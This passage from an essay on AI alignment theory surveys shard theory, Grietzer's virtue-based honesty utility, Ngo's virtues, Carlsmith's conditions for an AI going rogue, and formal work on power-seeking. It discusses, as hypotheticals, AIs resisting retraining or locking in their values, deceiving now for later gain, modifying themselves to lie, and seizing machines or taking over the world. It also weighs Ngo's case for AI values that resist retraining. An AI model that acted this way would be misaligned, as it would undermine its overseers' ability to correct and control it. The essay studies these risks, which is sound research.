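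A woman who stops to pat every dog she meets has similar choices. She could conclude that she likes patting dogs, that she wants the dogs around her to be happy, or that there should be as many happy dogs as possible. Only the last gives her something to increase without limit. A general-purpose search works equally well for any of these goals, so it gives her no reason to adopt one over another. Ruthenis also grants that people are not wrapper-minds, since their other impulses often override the planner or act without it.

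### The AI that makes diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how values might merge in an AI system. In its story, whose details Turner admits to making up, developers train an AI to make a lot of diamonds. They don't mind if it kills everyone, because they want to see whether they can give an AI any chosen value that lasts.

The developers begin with a network that has learned about the world by predicting data and imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects that they put in a diamond's place. Then they set it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond at the end of each. They also penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. Turner expects this to produce a diamond-shard that is active in most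 situations and favors plans more strongly the more diamonds they lead to. Other shards form too, including one for seeking power, because power helps with many of the tasks.

As the AI learns to predict what it will observe, it also has to predict its own behavior. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when there is a bag nearby. If he forgets this, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. By modelling its own shards, the AI learns that further training might make it care less about diamonds. The diamond-shard bids against plans that allow this, because they lead to fewer diamonds. The AI might install tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift, or limit how active each shard can become.

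Turner calls the next step a values handshake. The AI still has a shard for seeing diamonds, which is active when diamonds are close by. This shard might make it look at some diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired the 100 first, it could look at the others afterwards and would have more of everything its shards favour. The shards active at the time therefore all support a single policy, and the AI ends up with a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function", which means its values no longer depend on context.

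Turner added a note in December 2022 stressing that the story isn't about a pure diamond maximizer. He thinks it would be extremely hard to get an agent that reflects on its values and settles on a single ordinary quantity like diamonds. The AI in his story has a utility function with several terms, including power and winning games, though diamonds have a large weight.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers first posed the diamond problem, doubted that reflection would favour diamonds even to this extent. Developers have to reward the AI for thinking well to make it intelligent, and he expects this to produce many internal goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI may also come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds, alongside or instead of diamonds. What reflection does to these goals depends heavily on how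 the AI resolves conflicts between them.

Soares illustrates this with people. Most people care too much about others to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, but some could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might become consistent by deciding to care about people who are out of sight as well, or by caring less about people in front of him. Similarly, a person might love mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but we can't infer from that which will survive reflection. Soares finds no argument in Turner's story that the AI would settle on maximizing diamonds in particular.

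Turner replied that he had never claimed the AI would maximize diamonds, but he thought there was a simple reason to expect many of them. If the diamond-shard is strong when the AI chooses its utility function, it will steer the AI away from any function that leads to few diamonds. He agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the argument needs more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he thought Soares's example of mockery showed only that a value can be lost when it conflicts directly with other strong values that are more active during reflection. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples would merely compete for materials, and both could gain by dividing them, for instance by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

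This answers part of the objection, because if the diamond-shard is strong and active at the handshake, the AI has a good reason to keep diamonds in its utility function. Soares's example about killing at a distance is harder to answer, because there the value survives and reflection determines how far it extends. Reflection could likewise extend a diamond-shard to artificial diamonds or limit it to diamonds near the AI, and "more diamonds" would mean something different in each case.

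Turner's reply also depends on the diamond-shard being active when the AI reflects on its values. One participant in the discussion expected the final utility function to come mainly from the one or few shards most closely tied to reflection, perhaps a shard for doing science or for seeking power. The other shards would be like an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which a person plans around without thinking it morally valuable to eat ice cream. Another participant suggested treating reflection as one more training context, in which developers could reward the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Without such training, the diamond-shard's influence would depend on how well a habit learned in mazes carries over to the AI's thoughts about itself.

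## Values that concern how one acts

People value honesty, kindness and peace as well as things like dogs and diamonds. Someone who values honesty usually wants to act honestly now as well as later. Peli Grietzer thinks many human values are like this, and that AI systems could have such values too. In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023), he calls them praxis-based values and describes them with the formula "promote x x-ingly", as in promoting peace peacefully or science scientifically.

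A shard of this kind would plan ahead to promote its object, as the juice-shard learns to do, but it would rule out some plans, even effective ones, because of what they involve doing.

### Two ways of valuing honesty badly

Developers who want an AI to be transparent about what it is doing and why might try to make it maximize transparent behaviour over its lifetime. Grietzer objects that this AI would have a reason to seize control of the world, because people might otherwise change its values and make it less transparent. It would also deceive people now if it expected enough transparency later to make up for it. He also imagines an AI that finds that several of its values conflict when it deals with humans, so it kills everybody and makes new beings with whom the values never conflict.

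The developers might instead give the AI a rule such as "never lie". Grietzer expects an advanced AI to work around such a rule or remove it, and cites Turner's argument that a shard against killing would stay stubby. He wants an agent that tries to be transparent and works to remain so, but won't plot against anyone to stay transparent.

### Ten points for now and three for later

Grietzer describes the behaviour of such a shard with a utility function that has two terms. If the value is honesty, let $x(a)$ be a rating of how honest action $a$ is, and $F$ the total honesty of everything the agent does afterwards. The shard's utility is then

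$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid a]\big)$$

Both terms have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is lower. Grietzer gives no numbers, but for example, $f$ could range from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3.

A newspaper owner asks his columnist what she thinks of his memoir. She enjoyed the chapters about his childhood and found the rest dull. If she tells him so, he will cut back her column, and she expects to write only 100 more honest articles. If she tactfully talks only about the childhood chapters, she expects to write 300. If she calls the book a masterpiece, he will give her a column for life, and she expects to write 3,000. Suppose every 100 articles are worth one point, up to the limit of 3, and the answer itself adds at most one honest act to her lifetime total.

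| Answer | Present honesty | Future honesty | Utility | Lifetime total of honest acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truth | 10 | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| A tactful omission | 9 | 3 | 12 | 300.9 |
| A lie | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3,000 |

The columnist chooses the omission. An agent that totals its lifetime honesty would tell the lie. The columnist would also tell it if $g$ had no limit, because the lie would then score 30. With the limit, no future is worth more than 3 points to her, so she will never choose an answer that scores below 7 for present honesty when she has one that scores 10.

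This protection depends on her having an honest option. If the most honest thing she could do scored only 2 and would end her career, its utility would be $2 + 0$, and the lie would have the higher utility, $0 + 3$. The protection also depends on how honesty is rated. Someone might say that the omission deserves much less than 9, since the owner may think she liked the whole book. An agent that rates such omissions leniently could become very good at misleading people without saying anything false.

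The columnist falls between Pettit's two pacifists on the four tests of promotion. She responds to amounts of honesty, but only up to a limit. She will adopt a new means to future honesty if the means is itself honest enough, and she will accept a small lapse now for more honesty later, but not a large one. She also has some reason to create occasions for honesty, for example by starting another column.

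Grietzer doesn't assume that the shard contains explicit ratings or does any arithmetic. He also mentions a fuller version with a third term for how honest everyone else will be.

### Honesty that leads to more honesty

Grietzer thinks such a shard can become powerful only if its value is self-promoting. For honesty, this means that an agent who acts more honestly now can typically expect to act more honestly overall afterwards. The memoir case is an exception, because the least honest answer leads to the most honesty later. More often, a columnist who tells the truth gains readers who trust her and sources who will talk to her, which makes further honest work easier.

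Making a value self-promoting involves three requirements, and developers can't meet them for just any quality by rewarding it.

1. *The quality must generalise.* Reinforcing honest answers about money and health should also make honest answers about books more likely. If "honesty" were an arbitrary list of behaviours, a network might have to learn each one separately.
2. *Acting on the value must create opportunities to do so again.* Someone who dreams of great acting could become President of the United States first and then use her fame to attract directors. Or she could start in a regional theatre, where good performances bring better directors and better parts. The second route gives her less power in general, but what she gains is useful for acting, and this has to roughly make up for the difference.
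3. *The shard must be able to extend itself.* Otherwise it will degenerate in competition with other shards. Grietzer believes that it will extend itself if it meets the other two requirements, since each honest act would then strengthen the habit and lead to more chances to use it.

The first requirement may be hard to meet for some of the qualities Grietzer most wants, including corrigibility. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that people's goals can be manipulated, and that it is very hard to find a principled line between counselling someone and manipulating them. If there is no such line, a network trained to avoid manipulation may have no single concept to learn.

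Even a quality that meets all three requirements may not become a praxis-based value through training. Grietzer is agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement of apparently honest actions would produce the two-term structure. He believes that many central human values have this structure, which is some reason to think it natural. But human values may have it because of an especially sophisticated reward mechanism or something about the human environment. He claims that if an agent at or below human level already has such a shard and continues to learn from reward, the shard can persist and develop.

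Grietzer describes a finished value and the conditions under which it would last, but not the steps by which a truth-telling reflex would become that value. Turner explains the juice-shard step by step. Grietzer adds that in practice developers would want to instil several such values at once, and these would have to be compatible with one another and with training for other abilities.

### What the columnist maximizes

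The columnist always picks the action with the highest $U$, so in one sense she is maximizing something. Grietzer accepts this, since the same is true of any agent. But he distinguishes her from what he calls an intuitively consequentialist agent, which treats value as a sum of separate instances spread over space and time.

His later essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) gives a more exact test. It takes a complete history of the world, changes only whether the agent performs the act it is now considering, and measures how much the utility changes. For a consequentialist in Grietzer's sense, the utility changes very little. An agent that totals its lifetime honesty counts as a consequentialist by this test, since one lie lowers its total by a single honest act out of about 3,000. The columnist doesn't, because the present act accounts for up to 10 of her 13 possible points.

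Someone who knew the ratings and the limits could predict that she would refuse to lie about the memoir, so her utility function isn't empty in the way that a function assigning 1 to each of her actions would be. But the function refers to whatever she is doing at the time, so the 10 points are for Monday's act on Monday and for Tuesday's act on Tuesday. There is no single quantity that she tries to increase on both days, so she doesn't promote an outcome in the way that an agent maximizing paperclips does.

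### What Monday's self wants from Tuesday's

An agent may not keep a preference of this kind after reflecting on it. Suppose the columnist learns on Monday that the owner will question her about the memoir on Tuesday, chapter by chapter, so she can't leave anything out. On Monday, Tuesday's answer is just one of her future acts. She can expect 100 honest articles, worth 1 point, if she tells the truth, and 3,000, worth 3 points, if she lies. On Monday, she would therefore gain 2 points if she could turn herself into someone who will lie on Tuesday.

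Whether she does so depends on how honest making the change is. Leaving herself alone scores $10 + 1 = 11$, and the change earns 3 points for the future, so she will refuse if making it scores less than 8 for present honesty. Preparing to deceive someone tomorrow probably scores below 8. But if the rating covered only what she says, quietly editing her own values could score 10, for a total of 13, and she would do it. An AI that can modify itself might have this option. Grietzer wants an agent to cultivate its future valuing of honesty, but his formula counts only how honest its later actions are, so an agent that tells one lie and 3,000 truths scores very well.

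The low limit on $g$ reduces the temptation for Monday's self to change Tuesday's self. If Tuesday's self were going to write 300 honest articles anyway, Monday's self would gain nothing by changing her, or only a little if the second term levels off gradually. Monday's self also has less to gain when honesty is self-promoting, because a later self who is honest on each occasion will then be about as honest in total as one who aims at the total.

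Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* that even an agent that wanted to maximize something might do better to keep to the corresponding practice. He imagines a government that tries to promote democracy by having secret police find and kill anti-democratic agitators. The police get more money whenever they convincingly report finding one, so they may grow until they distort the government's whole effort. A government that promoted democracy only by democratic means wouldn't run this risk. This is a good argument against secret police, but it gives a maximizer only an instrumental reason to act democratically. Pettit's account of habits implies that a maximizing government would use undemocratic means if it found a safe way to do so.

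*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that agents needn't preserve their goals to be rational. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. If this is right, the columnist can let her honesty change without being irrational. But then the demand to take suitable means to her ends won't keep her preference in place, and whether it survives will depend on her training and on what she wants her later selves to be like.

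### A loyal friend who can plan a party

In April 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott asked whether instrumental convergence applies to agents driven by virtues. He imagined an AI that tries to embody certain traits and reasons about outcomes in order to do so. For example, an AI trying to be a good friend might sometimes organise a birthday party, and would then look for effective ways to make it a success.

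MacDermott considered what happens when training goes slightly wrong. If developers try to build an AI that maximizes human flourishing and get one that maximizes something a little different, its best strategy may be to take over the world. If they try to build a loyal friend, they may get a "schmoyal schmend", which has a trait similar to loyal friendship. He asked whether there was any reason to think that the best way to be a schmoyal schmend is to take over the world.

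One commenter doubted that anyone knows how to build a capable agent of this kind. An agent that reasons about outcomes has a general method for turning intelligence into action. It predicts what each course of action will lead to and chooses the best. The commenter had tried hard to find a similar method for virtues and failed. On this view, a virtue is a pattern in what an agent does, and something else has to produce the pattern. A programmer could write code for each situation a loyal friend might face. The resulting agent wouldn't seek power unless someone had programmed it to, but the work would grow with the number of situations.

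Another commenter replied that virtue requires practical wisdom, which in Aristotle's account includes understanding the consequences of one's actions. Intelligence would then help the agent act on its virtues. The objector agreed that acting on a virtue could involve predictions but still wanted an explicit rule for choosing, which the reply didn't give.

Grietzer's formula is such a rule, provided that the agent can rate how honest an act is. A more intelligent columnist will predict the future term better and will think of options, such as the tactful omission, that a less intelligent one would miss. Most of the difficulty is then in rating honesty, because the rating has to work for acts unlike any in training. An agent that searches widely is also likely to find acts that it rates as more honest than they are, just as evaluation-child finds plans that his mother overrates. Turner's reply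 may help here too, since an agent that cares about honesty does not want to fool itself about what is honest.

A comment in the same discussion shows why it can be hard to replace a virtue with an outcome. It describes an agent whose only job is to copy information about one part of the world to another, as a digital thermometer does when it displays the temperature of a room. If we asked an AI to minimise the difference between the display and the temperature, it could leave the display at 20 degrees and heat the room to match. An AI that only reported what it measured would have no reason to change the heating.

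Other commenters thought virtuous agents would still want power. One argued that power makes an agent more able to act virtuously, and that even an AI devoted to being an equal partner could acquire a great deal of power and force equality on everyone. MacDermott answered that this depends on whether the agent works hard now to be able to embody the virtue later, or embodies it now and accepts that it may be less able to later. He found both conceivable. Grietzer's columnist does some of each, but she gives at most 3 points to being able to embody the virtue later.

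Her limit stops her from gaining power by serious dishonesty, but not from gaining it honestly. If she could take over every newspaper in the country by announcing her intentions and doing exactly what she said, she might score $10 + 3 = 13$. Another value, such as respect for other people's independence, would have to rule this out.

Another commenter thought the answer depends on which tasks the virtue gives the agent's planner. Great power is of little use to a planner organising a party, but may be very useful to one with a very difficult or open-ended task. The commenter added that if we knew how to keep such a planner serving a virtue, we could probably use the same technique to keep it serving people. MacDermott suggested that doing a task for the sake of a virtue might limit which actions the agent considers. The first term of Grietzer's formula imposes such a limit only if the agent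 rates every step of its plan. If it rates only the decision to throw a party, its planner can use any means to find a venue.

### Good mathematics and good deeds

*After Orthogonality* (February 2026) extends the idea from single values to what Grietzer calls practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which good work reliably leads to more good work. His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that mathematics that is good in one way, such as having an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways. Grietzer infers that a mathematician doesn't need to choose between doing excellent mathematics and maximizing the amount of it, because the most excellent mathematics she could do is usually also about the best for future mathematics.

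He admits that the match isn't exact. If a billionaire promised research mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the long division would help mathematics more than proving any theorem.

Grietzer argues against final goals that an agent could pursue by any means, but he allows ordinary goals such as proving a particular theorem. His essay opens with a stronger claim, that "rational people don't have goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have goals". He grants in a note that one can still describe the mathematician as maximizing expected utility, although the utility function would look unnatural.

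Grietzer asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics would be safe and concludes that the prospects are "good, but not simple". He thinks such an AI would care about influencing the future only through excellent mathematical work. But it isn't obvious which actions count as part of that work. The candidates include picking up a pen, taking the bus to the office and perhaps buying amphetamines for a human mathematician, and opening a programming tool, searching for new papers or turning the Earth into computers for an AI. Similarly, an AI marriage counsellor on Mars might treat its clients with perfect tact while stripping the Earth of resources to become a better counsellor.

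He answers that agents also need virtues that apply to everything they do, such as kindness and honesty, and he describes these with the same two-term formula as in 2023. But the condition he attaches is easier to satisfy. There must almost always be a very kind act that also does a lot for future kindness, but the kindest act needn't be the one that does the most for it. In the memoir case, the tactful omission is such an act for honesty, because it scores 9 for the present and the full 3 for the future.

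Grietzer also claims that such values suit agents that learn from reward. When an agent's kindness leads to more kindness, the success reinforces being kind. But a lie can also earn a reward, for example by pleasing a newspaper's owner, so the claim holds only where kindness or honesty actually brings the reward.

In an appendix, Grietzer suggests how training might ensure this. Developers would have a model, probably a language model, rate how kind each action is. They would reward kindness but make the total reward level off. Grietzer keeps the first two requirements from 2023 and adds that the AI must always be able to become kinder and more capable together. For example, a nice engineering manager can keep learning better ways to manage nicely, even if the most effective managers are ruthless. He also wants developers to be able to use the trained AI to build a better judge of kindness,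 and then to repeat the process.

If training gave the columnist one point per honest act with no limit, the lie would earn 3,000 points and the omission 300.9. If the total levelled off at 300, both would earn 300. The limit removes the advantage of the lie but gives her no reason to prefer the omission, because the reward treats honesty today the same as honesty ten years from now. A learner that heavily discounted later rewards would refuse the lie, but it would also care less about staying honest in future. The priority on the present act, which is central to the proposal, would have to come from somewhere else.

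The essay reports no experiments. Manifund's *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, an undated funding proposal for the same line of work, includes plans to "begin to substantiate" the claims empirically and to produce testable guidelines for training language models.

One reader of the essay objected that Grietzer never asks what excellence would be for a machine. If machines by nature optimize, then "promote x x-ingly" becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which gives no guidance. If they have some other excellence, he needs to explain why it would agree with human virtues. The reader also thought that giving machines human virtues imposes an outside standard on them, as Grietzer accuses consequentialists of doing to science. Developers could answer that they only need an AI to learn kindness, whatever its nature. But Grietzer also claims that his form of agency is natural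 for AI systems, and his main examples, such as mathematics and friendship, are human practices.

### Virtues as a target for training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar recommendation with a different argument in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026). He compares the values that developers might try to give an AI by the power struggles they would cause. An AI that promotes outcomes has an incentive to gain power over people who disagree with it. Fixed rules are safer but too rigid, and people will fight over who gets to write them. An obedient AI will help whoever it obeys, even a terrorist or a dictator. Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty than politicians of any of these three kinds, and he suggests trying to give AI systems such virtues too.

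He thinks virtues generalise better than rules. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, while someone with the virtue of honesty makes sure others understand her. By this standard the columnist's omission looks questionable, which shows how much the rating matters.

Ngo's main claim about learned values is that virtues would resist retraining. Some researchers worry that an AI could find ways to preserve its values while people are trying to train it to have others, and Ngo hopes to make use of this tendency. An agent that promotes outcomes can talk itself into a white lie more easily than one with a strong commitment to honesty, so he expects an AI that starts out virtuous to keep its values better when somebody tries to train it to do harm. Companies might then be able to let outsiders retrain their models with less risk of misuse. The same resistance would be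 a problem if the original training had produced the wrong virtue and the developers wanted to correct it.

A commenter took nearly the opposite view, that reinforcement learning almost inherently corrodes virtue because it wears away any inclination to resist temptation. The commenter holds that an agent has to choose its virtues for itself, and that one with real integrity would resist outside pressure to adopt them. Grietzer expects reinforcement to sustain virtues that promote themselves. Neither offers measurements. They may be describing different kinds of training, since a columnist whose pay depends on her readers' trust will learn different habits from one whose pay depends on flattering the owner.

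Several other commenters thought virtues were too vague to be a target. One asked whom an AI should be kind to and what it should be dutiful to. Another warned that virtues leave an agent a lot of room to reinterpret a situation, so it can decide that its opponent has acted dishonourably and that aggression is therefore justice. That commenter also argued that anyone who could give an AI exactly the intended virtues could probably directly make it value humanity in the intended way. Ngo concedes that virtues give an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked, but he expects this to become true of AI systems in general.

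A supporter of consequentialism objected that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to one willing to do whatever it takes. Ngo suggests, as a partial answer, that honest agents can trust one another and so avoid infighting. Whether that is enough depends on how many such agents there are and how well they can recognise each other. Grietzer's condition doesn't settle this, because it concerns how well honesty produces more honesty, and a dishonest rival may have a different goal.

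One sympathetic commenter proposed giving an AI a utility function over its own virtues instead of over the state of the world. Unless that function gives special weight to the present act, the AI would be the kind of agent Grietzer warned against in 2023, one that deceives people today so that it can be more transparent over its lifetime.

Ngo doesn't entirely separate virtues from outcomes. When a commenter asked whether AI systems would still need values about consequences, he replied that someone who loves another person will naturally try to achieve good outcomes for them. An AI with this virtue would promote at least the good of those it loves. What it would do to strangers to benefit its loved ones would depend on its other virtues.

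## Whether power-seeking follows

Promoting outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to seek power.

Suppose a robot has a paperclip shard that passes all four tests of promotion. The robot makes one paperclip per step. It could stop for 20 steps to take over a neighbouring machine, after which it would make two per step. If the shard counts the paperclips made over the next $T$ steps, where $T$ is at least 20, carrying on as usual yields $T$ and taking over the machine yields $2(T-20)$. The takeover yields more only if

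$$2(T-20) > T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > 40$$

A shard that looks 30 steps ahead would get 20 paperclips from the takeover and 30 from carrying on. It maximizes paperclips, so it leaves the other machine alone.

The threshold depends on how useful the power is. If gaining it takes $k$ steps and multiplies the rate by $m$, it is worthwhile only when $T > mk/(m-1)$. With $k = 20$, $T$ must exceed about 22 steps if the power raises the rate tenfold, and 220 if it raises the rate by a tenth. The shard might instead value the whole future but give each step slightly less weight than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$. Taking over the machine is then worthwhile only if $\gamma^{20} > 1/2$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.966.

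### Active for five steps, caring about a thousand

A shard's time horizon is different from how long it is active. Suppose the paperclip shard is always active but counts only paperclips made in the next 10 steps. At every step, carrying on yields 10 paperclips within that horizon and starting a takeover yields none, so the shard could run the robot for a million steps without ever starting a takeover.

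Suppose the shard counts paperclips made over the next 1,000 steps but is active only when the robot sees wire, which happens for 5 steps at a time. The takeover would yield 1,960 paperclips instead of 1,000, so the shard bids for it. Five steps later the wire is out of sight, other shards control the robot's actions, and the robot abandons the takeover with 15 steps left to complete it.

The short activation protects the neighbouring machine only if the takeover needs the shard's continued support. A shard that plans ahead could use its 5 steps to write a program that finishes the takeover, or it could tie a piece of wire to the robot's arm so that the robot always has wire in view and the shard stays active.

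### What else has to be in place

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, listed conditions for an AI to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require the AI to search for plans and choose between them, to act on its planning in the case at hand, to keep to a plan long enough to carry it out, and to consider plans that involve going rogue. The robot that forgets about the takeover after 5 steps fails the third condition. An agent that never thinks of the other machine fails the fourth, but Carlsmith warns against relying on this if the agent would choose a rogue plan once it thought of it. Safety would then depend on a capable AI continuing to make the mistake of overlooking it.

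To be motivated to seek power, an AI needs some part that cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the AI to gain power and use it. One shard that looks more than 40 steps ahead could be enough, even if the agent's other values concern only its own conduct. The AI needn't value an outcome for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants to act in ways some ideal judge would approve of. If the judge would approve of the AI bringing about a certain result, power may help the AI do so.

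Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of the agency and motivation conditions by default, because companies want systems that can run a business or carry out a week-long coding project. He is less sure how far into the future their goals will extend. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future, though training could produce one by accident.

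The incentive conditions concern whether going rogue is the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money she would have to spend on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

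The risk of failure can matter more than the time horizon. Suppose the robot's takeover succeeds with probability $p$, and the factory scraps the robot if the takeover fails. The takeover then yields $2p(T-20)$ paperclips on average, compared with $T$ without it. With a 90% chance of success, the takeover yields more if the horizon is longer than 45 steps. With an even chance, it yields $T-20$, which is less than $T$ at any horizon. If failure only wasted the 20 steps, an even chance would be enough for horizons longer than 60 steps.

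Values that an agent honours mainly affect the employee's third consideration, which is what she would have to do to get the money. Carlsmith calls this inhibition. He thinks it would restrain an AI much less if the AI could easily take over the world in many different ways, since it could probably find one that its inhibitions didn't cover. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might find a way that involves nothing it counts as a lie. An AI that could take over this easily also wouldn't need to worry about failing, so even a slight use for power could be enough for it to decide to take over. He thinks much of the older literature assumed this situation, and that in other situations people have to examine the AI's options and motives in detail. He adds that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could forbid manipulation, hacking and taking over as well as lying,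 which might block most of the routes.

### Four dishes and an unknown guest

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, asks how well one can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. He defines the agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

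If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival is roughly an example, because a dead agent leaves the world to a single lottery, which a living agent could usually bring about by doing nothing. If a position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can raise its chance of getting what it likes, whatever that is, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will even accept a small enough risk to get there.

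Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no ranking of positions by power can always predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a case like this one. A restaurant will bring a guest one of four dishes at random. She can either strike one dish off the list, so that each of the others has a chance of 1/3, or raise the chance of one dish to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. A guest who hates one dish and likes the rest equally should strike it off, because the other option would leave her a 1/6 chance of getting the dish she hates. A guest who likes only one dish should raise its chance to 1/2, because striking off another would raise it to only 1/3. So we can't tell which option gives a guest more of the power she wants without knowing something about her tastes.

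Two restaurant guests with different tastes would both like to be able to order any dish, and agents with different goals would likewise both find absolute power useful. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet private life.

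Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. An agent with context-triggered values can't be certain of this. If the paperclip shard gains control of the second machine and then becomes inactive, the machine will serve whichever shard is active next. The paperclip shard therefore has less reason to seek power, unless it can also control how the robot uses the machine later.

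He briefly considers agents that have preferences about their own actions. An agent might be so averse to seeking power that it never does, so no goal is certain to lead to power-seeking. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it is more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so power-seeking might still be more likely than not. This reasoning depends on knowing nothing about the agent, whereas shard theorists hope to know something about what its training reinforced. If training often penalized the agent for taking control, it would more likely be averse to power than attracted to it.

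### A dollar, a million dollars and a stick of gum

Bostrom claims that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin tests this claim against the two main philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports it in a form that should worry anyone.

The probabilistic account needs a baseline, and one proposal is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines an applicant who will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, but the proposal implies that it doesn't, because doing nothing can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar faults in other fixed baselines and concludes that promotion is always relative to a named alternative, as it was for the quarrelling friends.

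He thinks this makes Bostrom's argument less worrying. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he almost always has more reason to eat people than to eat poison, because he is more likely to get what he wants that way. But this is no cause for alarm unless he often has to choose between the two. Similarly, almost any AI has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That makes it dangerous only if those are its only options, and people could usually give it others, for instance by guaranteeing every AI a basic income.

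An agent with a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that nearly every goal gives an agent such a reason. A million dollars helps him no more than one dollar if he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, and having a million dollars gets in the way if he wants to belong to the middle class.

Sharadin argues that, on the fit-based account, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. For example, if someone's goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes it, because the world then fits the goal better. Owning a vast fortune doesn't promote it, because the goal doesn't involve money.

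This last argument would also exclude ordinary means to an end. Filling a car's tank doesn't make the world more like one in which the driver is in Paris, but it helps the driver get there. We can't use an account that ignores such means to predict which means an agent will use. Sharadin notes that supporters of the fit-based account usually add a probabilistic part to deal with such cases, which brings back the question of what to compare an action with.

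One can reply to the probabilistic argument while accepting that promotion is relative to an alternative. Tarsney already compares one option with another, and still finds that agents with very different goals favour a position that lets them do almost anything. Having a modest goal does little to prevent this. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure of succeeding. Similarly, suppose somebody with a dollar has a 99.9% chance of getting gum by the end of the year, and controlling every shop in the country would raise it to 99.99%. Compared with keeping the dollar, taking control promotes his goal, because any increase in probability counts. Sharadin's own example avoids this result partly because he wants the gum right now, which leaves no time to take over the shops.

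The reply shows that there is a reason, but it can be very weak. The man who wants gum gains 0.09 percentage points, and he would lose more than that if the attempt carried a 1% risk of ending in prison with no gum. Any other value that opposed the takeover could also outweigh so small a gain. Sharadin suspects that most such reasons are weak. He makes a similar point about open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Extreme resources would help with such a goal, but *pursuing* them is difficult and can go badly wrong, so pursuing moderate resources may help more. The robot that faces even odds of ending up as scrap is an example.

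So the reply is strongest when an agent can gain power with little effort and risk, and either wants something without limit or cares about little else. If the paperclip shard has a horizon of 1,000 steps and the takeover is sure to succeed, the robot gains 960 paperclips, and only a strong opposing value would stop it from taking over.

### Seeking power without choosing well

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose a robot can either enter a room with several states or switch off and stay in one state forever. It will usually do better in the room, because most assignments put the highest reward somewhere other than the off state. Turner (2022) extended these results in his doctoral thesis to a wide range of decision procedures,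 including many that don't choose optimally.

Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli stated the general condition, which they call retargetability, in 2022. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing some setting inside it, or in the process that produced it, would redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Suppose an apple is on the kitchen table, and juice, cake and nuts are in a locked pantry. To eat anything from the pantry, an agent must get the key, which gives it some power over what it eats. Let $\theta$ list how strongly the agent is drawn to each food. Let $A$ contain only the apple and $B$ the three pantry foods, and let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent eats something in $X$. A relabelling $\phi$ rearranges the numbers in $\theta$, for example by swapping the apple's number with the juice's.

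The agent is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there are $n$ relabellings $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ such that, for every arrangement $\theta$ of the same numbers with $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$,

$$f(B \mid \phi_i\theta) > f(A \mid \phi_i\theta) \quad \text{for each } i$$

Different relabellings must also never produce the same result, so $\phi_i\theta \neq \phi_j\theta'$ whenever $i \neq j$ and both $\theta$ and $\theta'$ favour $A$. In words, whenever the agent favours the apple, there are $n$ swaps that would each send it to the pantry instead, and no two of these swaps lead to the same set of tastes. Each arrangement that favours the apple then has $n$ arrangements of its own that favour the pantry. It follows that

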